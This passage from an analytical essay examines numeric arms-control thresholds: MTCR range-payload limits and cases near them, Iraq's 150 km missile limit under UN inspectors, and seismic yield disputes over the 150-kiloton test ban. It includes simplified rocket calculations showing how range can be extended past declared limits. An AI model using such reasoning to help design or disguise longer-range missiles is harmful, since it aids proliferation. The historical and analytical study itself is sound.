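Every missile has a curve like this, while the Category I line is a single point, 500 kg at 300 km. The trade-off clause stops an exporter from avoiding Category I by advertising only the most convenient part of the curve. A missile sold as carrying 450 kg for 600 km could carry 500 kg for more than 300 km, so it belongs in Category I. The *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017), a US government guide for export officials, notes that a space launcher advertised for satellites lighter than 500 kg may also be able to send a heavier load more than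 300 km.

The clause is less useful against a missile whose range-payload curve passes just below the 300 km, 500 kg point. The example missile can carry 500 kg only 276 km, so it is legitimately outside Category I. But a country with a 380 kg nuclear warhead could still fire it 303 km. Adding 120 kg of propellant, an increase of 6 per cent, would let it carry 500 kg the full 300 km.

The example missile is also hard for an outsider to classify. Range rises with the square of exhaust speed, so if an outsider estimated 2,300 m/s and the true figure were 2,400, an error of 4 per cent, the missile could carry 500 kg exactly 300 km and would belong in the strictest category. Flight tests help, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that foreign observers could usually work out range and payload by monitoring a rocket programme. But a test shows only how far the missile flew with the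 payload it carried that day.

Iraq used the trade-off during its war with Iran in the 1980s. The Soviet Scud missile could carry about 1,000 kg for 300 km, but Tehran was at least 525 km from the Iraqi border. Iraqi engineers cut the warhead's weight, added propellant and reached about 600 km. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council limited Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 km.

### Iskander-E and BrahMos

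The advertised figures for Iskander-E are 20 km and 20 kg below the two MTCR limits. *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, a missile profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the Russian army's own version a range of up to 500 km and a payload of 480 to 700 kg. *The Iskander-M and Iskander-K*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), estimates that this version can fly roughly 500 km with the 700 kg warhead, and up to twice as far with a lighter warhead and a different trajectory.

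The published weights suggest that the two versions share a body. CSIS gives launch weights from 3,800 to 4,020 kg, and the 220 kg difference equals the gap between the lightest and heaviest warheads. Subtracting the warhead leaves 3,320 kg in both cases, and Rosoboronexport's figures for the export version give the same result.

If the bodies really are identical, 280 km is far too short. In the same simplified calculation, using RUSI's estimate of roughly 2,500 m/s for the exhaust speed, a missile that carried 700 kg for 500 km would carry 480 kg for about 600 km. To reduce that to 280 km by changing the hardware, the manufacturer would have to remove about 520 kg of propellant, more than a fifth of the total, and add something equally heavy to keep the launch weight the same. The manufacturer could much more easily program the missile to fly a shorter path, or leave the missile unchanged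 and list a shorter range in the brochure.

This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because the calculation ignores air resistance, which matters for a missile that flies as low as Iskander does, and Rosoboronexport may have copied the Russian army's launch weight into its sales material. CSIS records that Armenia bought the missile in 2016 and Algeria in 2017, so those two governments are better placed to know.

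The missile's category depends on what explains the 280 km figure. If Iskander-E has less propellant or a weaker motor, it may really be a 280 km missile. If only software or the declared figure keeps it under 300 km, it belongs in Category I, because the annex's limits apply to what the design can do. But Russia, a member since 1995, decides for itself how to classify its exports.

BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had an advertised range of 290 km. Its 200 to 300 kg warhead was well below the 500 kg payload threshold for Category I, so the relevant limit was the 300 km range threshold for Category II, which applies regardless of payload. Russia was supplying technology to India, which was outside the regime, and the advertised range put the missile 10 km under that limit.

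India joined the MTCR in June 2016 and tested a BrahMos with a range of about 450 km in March 2017. Nine months is very little time to redesign a supersonic missile, so the original could probably already be extended, either by adding fuel or by using flight paths its makers had chosen not to use. A cruise missile's range depends heavily on altitude, because thin air creates less drag. Under the MTCR annex, range is calculated for the most fuel-efficient flight profile, so restricting the flight path in software would not have lowered the missile's range for export control purposes.

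Indian engineers may also have started early. India applied for membership in June 2015, and although Italy blocked the application that October, the engineers had good reason to expect the restriction to be lifted. They could have designed new hardware during the 21 months between the application and the test. Either way, the constraint on BrahMos was mainly political. India has since become a supplier itself, and in 2022 the Philippines, which is not a member, ordered the 290 km version.

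### South Korea's moving ceiling

In 1978 South Korea tested its first ballistic missile, which its engineers had developed from an American air-defence missile, the Nike Hercules. The United States worried about an arms race on the peninsula, and in 1979 South Korea agreed to keep the range of missiles it built for itself below 180 km. That was enough to reach Pyongyang from near the border, but not the north of North Korea.

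In 2001 the two governments raised the ceiling to 300 km with a 500 kg payload, and South Korea joined the MTCR. The Arms Control Association describes the higher ceiling as a concession to secure South Korea's membership. The new guidelines did not limit the range of cruise missiles with payloads of 500 kg or less. South Korea kept its ballistic missiles under the ceiling and developed the Hyunmoo-3 series of cruise missiles, whose longest-range version can fly about 1,500 km, far enough to reach all of North Korea.

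The next revision, in October 2012, let South Korean ballistic missiles reach all of North Korea too, and replaced the single limit on range and payload with a sliding scale.

| Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---|
| 800 km | 500 kg |
| 500 km | 1,000 kg |
| 300 km | 2,000 kg |

This scale fits how missiles work much better. With the same exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s and no air resistance, a missile with 564 kg of structure and 2,532 kg of propellant would carry 500 kg for 800 km and 1,000 kg for 500 km, both exactly on the scale, and 2,000 kg for about 254 km, a little under it. An engineer who built this missile to the limit at one payload would therefore gain almost nothing by switching to another. The scale also let South Korea put a bigger conventional warhead on a shorter-range missile, which it wanted for attacking bunkers.

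South Korea quickly developed missiles up to the new limit. It tested a 500 km missile in June 2015 and announced that October that it would deploy 800 km missiles in 2017.

In 2017, after a series of North Korean missile and nuclear tests, the United States agreed to remove the payload limit and keep only the 800 km range limit. South Korea then developed Hyunmoo-4, with a reported payload of 2,000 kg at 800 km, four times what the 2012 scale had allowed at that distance. Removing the payload limit also weakened the range limit, because a missile that can carry 2,000 kg for 800 km can carry a lighter warhead much further. If Hyunmoo-4's structure weighed 1,500 kg, the simplified calculation would give it a range of more than 1,400 km with a 500 kg warhead, yet it would still have met an 800 km limit at its declared payload.

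Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in ended the guidelines in May 2021. South Korea had mostly kept to the limits for four decades, but the United States raised them whenever the threat from North Korea made them too burdensome for its ally.

### Large drones

The Category I definition did not distinguish between a cruise missile and a large reconnaissance drone. This mattered little in 1987, but by the 2010s the United States was making drones such as the Predator and Reaper that allies wanted to buy, and the presumption of denial applied to the larger ones. American manufacturers complained that foreign competitors were taking their sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) names China and the United Arab Emirates as reported exporters of Category I drones. Neither country belongs to the regime, although China agreed in 1992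 to follow its guidelines. An Emirati official denied that the UAE produced or exported such drones.

The United States first tried to change the rule for everyone. In March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain speed into Category II, while excluding cruise missiles from the change. The proposal included a method for measuring that speed, which the annex lacked. Any change to the annex needs consensus, and the members did not agree. The 2024 annex still puts reconnaissance drones in the same Category I entry as cruise missiles, with no speed limit.

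On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration unilaterally announced that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk as examples. The administration could do this because the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), Christopher Ford, the State Department official in charge, defended the change as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept the policy.

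The choice of 800 km/h has some engineering logic. The MTCR handbook gives typical speeds of 360 to 640 km/h for drones and describes cruise missiles as flying at high subsonic speeds, below 900 km/h. Slow aircraft are also easier to shoot down. But speed does not directly determine whether a drone can carry a nuclear weapon to its target, and the Congressional Research Service calls the effects on proliferation uncertain. Experts have worried for at least 25 years that countries could turn drones into cruise missiles, though RAND, an American research organisation, played down the risk in reports in 2014 and 2018.

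Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, raised a different objection in 2018. If members relaxed the rule for drones because armies now used them in ordinary wars, members could later make the same argument for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. The United States has since relaxed its drone export policy somewhat.

In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR exempts. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the change modest and argues for more radical reform, on the grounds that the selective spread of American missiles and drones is useful to US security. Supporters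 of the old rule strongly disagree, since the regime is based on the idea that suppliers should hold back even when a sale is attractive.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control office, stopped requiring a licence to export commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and related technology. In August it raised the endurance at which national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026), a German defence press article, explains that the technology has become available even to hobbyists.

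Drones with a range of at least 300 km remain under missile technology controls after that change, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls Alongside President's New Tariffs* (2026). A drone that cruises at 100 km/h covers 300 km in three hours, so at that speed the 300 km and three-hour thresholds coincide. A faster drone could cover 300 km in less time but would still fall under the missile controls.

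### Did the regime slow the spread of missiles?

The MTCR's best-known success is the end of Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. The Arms Control Association also credits the MTCR with helping to end missile or space launcher programmes in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, and with hampering those in Libya and Syria. The regime made parts harder to buy and damaged the reputation of missile programmes. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining.

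Over the same period, Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan all deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, each with some foreign help. China, which was not a member, contributed heavily to Pakistan's programme, and North Korea became a major supplier itself. The regime seems to have worked best against countries that needed components from its members or wanted good relations with them, and worst against those that could buy elsewhere.

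This comparison doesn't prove that the MTCR caused the cancellations. Argentina and South Africa also changed governments, and the United States put direct pressure on several of the countries. The MTCR's effect is hard to separate from these other influences because nobody can observe how many missiles the countries would have built without it.

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that export controls could slow the spread of missiles with ranges above 1,000 km but not stop it, and that forecast has held up well. The office was less hopeful about shorter ranges, since more than a dozen countries outside the five declared nuclear powers already had missiles that could fly 300 to 600 km or were developing them. Cheap satellite navigation had also removed most of the difficulty of guiding a cruise missile.

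South Korea is hard to count as a success. It shelved early programmes, and the limits delayed its longer-range ballistic missiles by decades. But it kept its engineers, built whatever each revision of the limits allowed, and by 2024 was displaying the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a reported warhead of about eight tonnes.

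## Iraq's 150-kilometre missile limit, 1991 to 2003

In 1991 the UN Security Council limited Iraq's ballistic missiles to a range of 150 km and sent inspectors to enforce the limit. The inspectors worked in Iraq from that spring until they withdrew in December 1998, and returned in November 2002. Because the limit stayed the same throughout, Iraq's missile programme is a rare case where the effect of a cutoff can be compared with and without inspectors present.

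### What Resolution 687 left in place

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms. It required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons and any work on nuclear ones, but it banned ballistic missiles only if their range was greater than 150 km. Iraq had to surrender the banned missiles, their major parts, and the plants that made or repaired them, and promise not to develop or acquire such missiles again. The resolution's arms embargo also barred other countries from selling Iraq any weapons or parts.

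The missile clause set a range limit but did not specify a payload. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), a review by the UN commission that ran the later inspections, notes that a monitoring plan approved in 1991 extended the ban to any delivery system that could exceed 150 km "regardless of payload". In practice, the inspectors agreed with Iraq on a standard payload of 300 kg for its main new missile, because almost any missile with a range near 150 km would exceed that limit with a lighter warhead.

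The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded in its 2004 report for the CIA that allowing Iraq missiles with ranges up to 150 km had kept its missile scientists employed and its factories largely intact. Missile work remained a priority even in 1995, when the economy was near its lowest point. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report of a briefing on the first inspectors' work, describes Iraqi designs with theoretical ranges of 149.7 and 149.8 km. The inspectors doubted that Iraq meant to produce its new missile, because the army had not ordered any. They thought the programme was a way to keep engineers in practice until Saddam Hussein wanted longer-range missiles again.

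### Why the inspectors added a diameter limit

A missile with a range of 149.7 km can fly farther if its engine runs for longer, which raises its final speed. According to the CIA's *Liquid-Propellant Missile Developments*, the engine of the Al Samoud, Iraq's main liquid-fuelled missile of the 1990s, gave 3.5 tonnes of thrust, and the missile weighed about 610 kg once its fuel was gone. Near the end of the burn, the engine would therefore add about 50 metres per second to the missile's speed every second. Ignoring air resistance, a 150 km flight needs a speed of about 1,200 metres per second, so one extra second of burn adds about 12 km. The 300 metres between 149.7 km and the limit came to about a fortieth of a second of burn.

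In 1993 an Iraqi missile engineer, Muzhir Al Tamimi, proposed widening the missile's body from 500 mm to 750 mm. Iraq disclosed the design to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which ran the inspections. On 17 March 1994 its chairman, Rolf Ekeus, replied by letter that such a large diameter was "not appropriate or justified" for a missile with a range under 150 km. He prohibited any diameter over 600 mm.

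The volume of a fuel tank of a given length grows with the square of its diameter. Going from 500 to 750 mm would have more than doubled the volume, while 600 mm allowed an increase of 44 per cent. Iraq could have flown a 750 mm missile with its tanks part full, passed every test at 149 km, and filled the tanks after the inspectors left. UNMOVIC explains that the range of a missile in a development flight test depends on the fuel load, the payload and the engine's shut-off time, all of which engineers can change later. The diameter is harder to change, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure before the missile has flown.

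The diameter limit may also have been meant to stop Iraq from building a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. ISIS, an American institute that studies nuclear weapons programmes, reported in January 2003 that inspectors thought Iraq could not fit a nuclear warhead on a missile narrower than 600 mm. The warhead Iraq had been designing before the Gulf War was 800 mm wide.

UNSCOM also restricted engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that Iraq owned in large numbers. The engine was powerful enough for a ballistic missile, and before the war Iraq had based designs with ranges of 300 and 500 km on the SA-2. The inspectors prohibited Iraq from converting SA-2s to hit ground targets or using their parts in missiles that did. They also banned tests of SA-2 engines that had shut-off valves or were modified to burn longer. A ballistic missile needs to stop its engine at a chosen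 speed, so a shut-off valve on an anti-aircraft engine was a sign of conversion. These limits mattered because Iraq could not reliably make liquid-fuelled engines itself.

A similar limit applied to the equipment for making solid-fuel missiles. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* describes a 210-litre cap on propellant mixers, which forced Iraq to cast the motor of its Al Fatah missile from five batches of propellant. Iraq had trouble making good motors this way, largely because the quality of its raw materials varied.

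Iraq never formally accepted the diameter and engine limits, but UNMOVIC reports that it produced no missile that exceeded them while the inspectors were there. In 1994 the head of Iraq's weapons industry, Husayn Kamil, held a competition between a 600 mm design and the existing 500 mm one, and the narrower missile won.

### Al Samoud 2

The 500 mm missile was unstable, and its engineers struggled to make it reach the permitted range. They cut the warhead from 300 kg to between 200 and 250 kg, and in late 2001 a test with 240 kg reached 151 km. By then Iraq had turned to a wider missile. Muzhir had taken over the programme in 1999, after the inspectors left, and in June 2001 the minister for military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, approved a version 760 mm wide. This missile, Al Samoud 2, first flew that August, and the army received it in December.

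Iraqi officials told the CIA's investigators that a stable missile should be between 8 and 14 times as long as it is wide, and ideally 12.5 times. The old missile was 7.6 metres long, about 15 times its width, so Iraq had a real reason to widen it. At that length, a 600 mm body would have stayed within the inspectors' limit and given a ratio of 12.7, close to the ideal, while the 760 mm body Iraq chose would have given 10. The investigators rejected the idea of an ideal ratio and thought Iraq wanted room for more fuel. A more convincing Iraqi explanation is that it saved time to use parts from the HY-2, an anti-ship missile that Iraq already owned and whose airframe was 760 mm wide.

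The CIA's records of ground tests show that the engineers used only part of the new space. In 2000 and 2001, the longer engine tests of the old missile typically used about 700 litres of fuel and oxidiser. Most tests of Al Samoud 2 used about 975 litres, over a third more. Tanks as long as the old ones but 760 mm wide would have held more than 1,600 litres.

Iraq also bought about 380 SA-2 engines abroad, which broke the arms embargo. A senior Iraqi official told the CIA's investigators that about 280 came through a Polish company by the end of 2001 and another 100 through a second supplier. Iraq had more than 200 others from its own damaged anti-aircraft missiles. It aimed to build ten Al Samoud 2 missiles a month, so the combined stock was enough for nearly five years.

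### The flights and the expert panel

Iraq's own declaration to the UN on 7 December 2002 and a later monitoring declaration gave data showing that its Al Samoud 2 and Al Fatah missiles had both flown beyond the 150 km limit. Hanely (2003) reported in *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles*, an Associated Press article, that Al Samoud 2 exceeded 150 km on 13 of its 40 test flights. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives its longest flight as 183 km and Al Fatah's as 161 km. Iraq argued that the test missiles had flown without their full load of warhead and guidance equipment, and that an operational missile would stay under the limit.

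The chief inspector, Hans Blix, put the question to a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States, who met in New York on 10 and 11 February 2003. The panel calculated the design's range from Iraq's technical data, so it did not have to decide which test flights were representative. According to UNMOVIC's briefing to the Security Council on 14 February, the panel found unanimously that both declared variants of Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) calls the missile "inherently capable" of greater ranges. The finding covered the missile as Iraq had deployed it, which weakened the argument about test loads.

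The panel could not decide whether the Al Fatah missile exceeded the 150 km limit and asked for more data, but the inspectors left before the question was resolved. The missile was 500 mm wide and used solid fuel, so neither the diameter cap for liquid-fuelled missiles nor the SA-2 rules applied to it. The CIA's investigators later estimated its range at 180 km. Iraq fired between 12 and 16 of them during the 2003 war.

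On 21 February the inspectors ordered Iraq to start destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles by 1 March. Iraq complied, and had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads by 17 March, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The 72 missiles were probably more than half of those Iraq had built, since the CIA thought the most likely total was 130. Another 25 remained to be destroyed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The invasion began days later, and Iraq fired about five of the missiles at the advancing forces.

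### A modest breach or a base for longer ranges

Victor Mizin, a former UN missile inspector, told Hanely that the Al Samoud 2's violation of the limit "isn't particularly worrisome". He saw the ban more as a political move, meant to show that inspections worked while Washington was threatening war. Aaron Karp, an expert on missile proliferation, thought Iraq had a point about the test loads. Two-thirds of the flights had stayed within the limit, and the largest overshoot was 33 km. Inspectors had known about the original Al Samoud since its rollout in 1997.

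In the Washington Institute's *Iraq's al-Samoud* (2003), the former Pentagon official Richard Speier argued that the missile mattered because Iraq could develop it into a longer-range one. He noted that a body 760 mm wide could hold 2.3 times as much propellant as a 500 mm body of the same length. On this basis, the former UN inspector Robert Schmucker estimated that the missile could fly nearly twice as far. Speier also thought that Iraq could use it as one stage of a two-stage missile with a range of more than 1,000 km. He wrongly believed that Iraq had imported all 380 engines after the Security Council's final warning in November 2002.

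UNMOVIC's inspectors looked for such projects and noted that the wider body could hold two SA-2 engines side by side, but they found no evidence that Iraq was trying this. After the invasion, the CIA's investigators recovered drawings dated 23 August 2000 which showed that Iraq had designed two missiles with clustered engines. One had two engines, an estimated range of at least 500 km, and the same 760 mm body, tanks and warhead as Al Samoud 2. The other had five engines, a wider body and a range of about 1,000 km. The drawings are dated ten months before Huwaysh approved Al Samoud 2, although Iraqi officials gave conflicting accounts of when the work began.

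Neither clustered missile got past the design stage, and the two-engine version would have needed better guidance than Iraq had. Even so, the drawings support Speier's concern more than Mizin's reassurance. The deployed Al Samoud 2 was a battlefield missile that flew somewhat past the 150 km limit, but its body and the large stock of engines would have saved Iraq much of the work on a 500 km missile.

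### What the inspectors caught, and when

| Iraqi project | Period of work | When inspectors learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| G-1, an SA-2 converted to hit ground targets | 1991–1993 | 1995 |
| 750 mm missile design | 1993–1994 | By March 1994, before any flight |
| SA-2 conversion with an estimated 300 km range | 1997–1998 | Apparently never |
| Clustered-engine designs | 2000–2002 | Not before they left in 2003 |
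| Al Samoud 2 | 2001–2003 | Late 2002, mainly from Iraq's declarations |

The diameter limit let inspectors identify the 750 mm missile as a violation while it was still a design, which a flight test could not have done. They were much less successful with work that Iraq hid. Iraq flight-tested the G-1 in secret until April 1993, and the inspectors learned of the tests only after Husayn Kamil defected in 1995. Iraq claimed that the G-1 stayed under 150 km with a 450 kg warhead and a reduced fuel load, but the inspectors judged the design capable of a longer range.

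An Iraqi official described the 1997 conversion to the CIA's investigators, who could not confirm his account. He said engineers flew two converted SA-2s on unusually flat paths to keep them within 150 km, although the engineers thought the missile could reach 300 km. If that is true, radar would have shown the flights staying within the range limit, even though the conversion itself broke the SA-2 rules.

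UNMOVIC credits the combination of design limits, cameras, tagged parts, import checks and site visits with preventing banned missiles until 1998, though it had inherited that system and wanted to keep it. Other pressures also restrained Iraq. It wanted the UN to lift sanctions, and the CIA's investigators concluded that Husayn Kamil's defection stopped nearly all long-range missile work until 1998. But what happened after the inspectors left is hard to explain unless their presence had also held Iraq back. Within three years, Iraq had widened the missile, imported the engines and delivered Al Samoud 2 to its army. The inspectors ordered the missile's destruction less than three months after they returned.

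## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Inspectors in Iraq could check a missile's diameter with a tape measure, but the United States and the Soviet Union had to judge the size of each other's tests from thousands of kilometres away, by how much they shook the ground.

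### Choosing the number

The Soviet weapons agencies first wanted a descending scale, with one or two tests above 1,000 kilotons, three or four of 500, and so on. This would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and the Soviet delegates doubted they could defend a limit that allowed 1,000-kiloton tests. The American delegates would not discuss figures. In about three weeks the delegations agreed on everything else and printed the text on treaty paper, with a gap for the number.

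Ten years later, Bill Hyland, a former deputy to Nixon's secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told one of the Soviet negotiators how the leaders had chosen the limit, and the negotiator recorded it in his diary. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this far too high, and he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was still a little high, and at the summit Nixon proposed 150. Brezhnev conferred with two colleagues in another room and accepted. Gromyko kept insisting on 200, since the Americans had already agreed to it, until the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen.

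Van der Vink and Paine give a nearly opposite account. They write that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon offered 100 in Moscow. Kissinger then raised the offer overnight because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing below 150. The two accounts contradict each other about Kissinger, and the diary entry is second-hand. In both, though, the Pentagon pushes the limit up, and nobody argues that anything about a nuclear weapon changes at 150 kilotons.

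Foreign seismometers could easily monitor a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons too. Van der Vink and Paine think the limit was set at 150 because this disturbed the American weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could no longer hold very large tests in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas, but the Soviet Union had a site on the remote Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where it had held tests of up to about 3,000 kilotons.

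By then both countries had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads. Between 1969 and 1973 the Soviet Union conducted 18 tests above 150 kilotons and the United States seven. The limit took effect only at the end of March 1976, officially to leave time for the companion treaty on peaceful explosions, and both countries used the interval for a last round of large tests. The American tests included prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that these tests had produced enough data to certify the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles and a new bomb, the B83. He said the United States normally assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

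### How to read a yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure the height of these waves at many stations, correct for distance, take the logarithm and average the results to get a magnitude. They convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula that they derive from explosions of known size. The Columbia University seismologist Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, calculated this formula for Shagan River, the part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan where the largest tests took place after 1976:

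magnitude = 4.483 + 0.787 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

This formula gives a magnitude of about 6.20 for a 150-kiloton test and about 6.43 for a 300-kiloton test. Because doubling the yield raises the magnitude so little, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. Readings from single stations scatter by 0.2 or more, so Sykes averaged readings from up to 100 stations and corrected for those that usually read high or low.

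Averaging does not correct for differences in geology. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits the wave well. Sykes used a difference of 0.35 magnitude units between the two sites for explosions in similar rock, so the constant in the Nevada formula is about 4.13 instead of 4.48.

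Suppose the Soviet Union sets off 140 kilotons at Shagan River, and an American analyst reads the magnitude on the Nevada formula:

4.483 + 0.787 × log₁₀(140) ≈ 6.17

(6.17 − 4.13) ÷ 0.787 ≈ 2.59

10^2.59 ≈ 390 kilotons

The legal test appears to be more than twice the limit. The same error multiplies every yield estimate by 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.787), or about 2.8. In practice the error could be larger, because most American tests took place in softer rock, which passes on less of the energy. Sykes puts the overall difference at 0.4 to 0.5 magnitude units.

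The analyst can subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula, and the answer then depends heavily on the size of the correction. If the true difference is 0.35, the 140-kiloton test gives these results:

| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 390 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 220 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 140 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 105 kilotons |

Too large a correction could make an illegal test look legal. With a correction of 0.45, a 200-kiloton test would appear to be just under the 150-kiloton limit.

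American officials had seen the problem in one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well. The Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

### The accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a geological correction. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they chose a correction about half as large as the evidence suggested, which Evernden and Marsh give as 0.2. On the figures in the table, this smaller correction made a legal 140-kiloton test look like a clear violation.

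The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and in 1987 called some of its tests "a likely violation" of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, made the fullest argument for this view in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). It accepted that nobody could be sure of the correction for Kazakhstan, but argued that the relative sizes of tests at the same site are reliable because the geology is the same. By that comparison, the Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as large as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at half the limit, which the foundation thought "strains credulity".

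The comparison was sound, but the Soviet Union had probably tested well below the limit. Sykes estimated that it conducted only three tests between 120 and 400 kilotons from 1970 to June 1979, all in 1972 and 1973, so the gap began before the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a suggestion that the Soviet Union had later moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan, which would explain the rise without cheating.

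Seismologists could also estimate yields without the disputed correction by using surface waves, which travel along the ground. Surface waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle lose little energy to the hot rock under Nevada. Sykes and Ines Cifuentes used them in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) and found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons.

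Evidence about Soviet warheads also suggested that the official correction of 0.2 was too small. American intelligence estimated, without using seismic data, that the missiles the Soviet Union deployed in the mid-1970s carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. Using the official correction, Evernden and Marsh found few Soviet tests in that range, but five at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, the estimates for those five tests fell to 400 to 500 kilotons.

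In Evernden and Marsh's analysis, the largest Soviet tests after 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, even with a correction of 0.45 for Kazakhstan. They suspected remaining errors in the seismology and argued that a designer would learn nothing at 175 kilotons that was not available at 150. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but the same method put about as many American tests above it.

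Some of the accusations also relied on a misuse of the measurement error. In the 1980s officials described American estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of them would fall between half and twice the true yield. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That was possible but unlikely, since a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only about once in 40 times. A 200-kiloton test had roughly a one-in-five chance of appearing legal, but if the errors were random, the chance that five such tests would all appear legal was less than one in 2,000.

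Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute helped officials who opposed any further limits on testing, because it delayed talks on a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, similarly said in 1988 that time spent on monitoring methods suited only to large, legal tests would make a complete ban easier to resist.

### Measuring on site in 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave. The administration claimed accuracy within 30 per cent, but at around 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre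 changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests, with an agreed yield of between 100 and 150 kilotons. At the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department still declared the test legal, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that measurements from distant seismic stations, a method Washington distrusted, had put the yield at 140. All these readings were consistent with a legal test, since 163 is within 30 per cent of 150.

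The Soviet test followed at Shagan River on 14 September. According to the New York Times, the American and Soviet on-site measurements came to 115 and 122 kilotons. Sykes found that his seismic formula agreed with both.

The test was useful for calibration, because once seismologists knew the true size of one explosion at the site, they could check their readings of all the others. It could not show whether the Soviet Union had cheated in the past, because its yield had been agreed. The two governments never officially published the measurements. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, complained to the Senate that the United States was keeping them classified although the Soviet Union did not object to their release. Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own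 seismic stations around the Soviet site in 1986.

Another check came from Soviet scientists, who in 1989 published the yields of some of their older tests. Sykes derived a version of his formula without these figures, and its estimates agreed closely with three of them, at 125, 140 and 165 kilotons. The Soviet authors did not control the data behind the formula, so the agreement was good evidence that the published yields were genuine.

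In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence had suggested one. The Senate approved the treaty that September, 14 years after the limit took effect.

### Clustering near 138 kilotons

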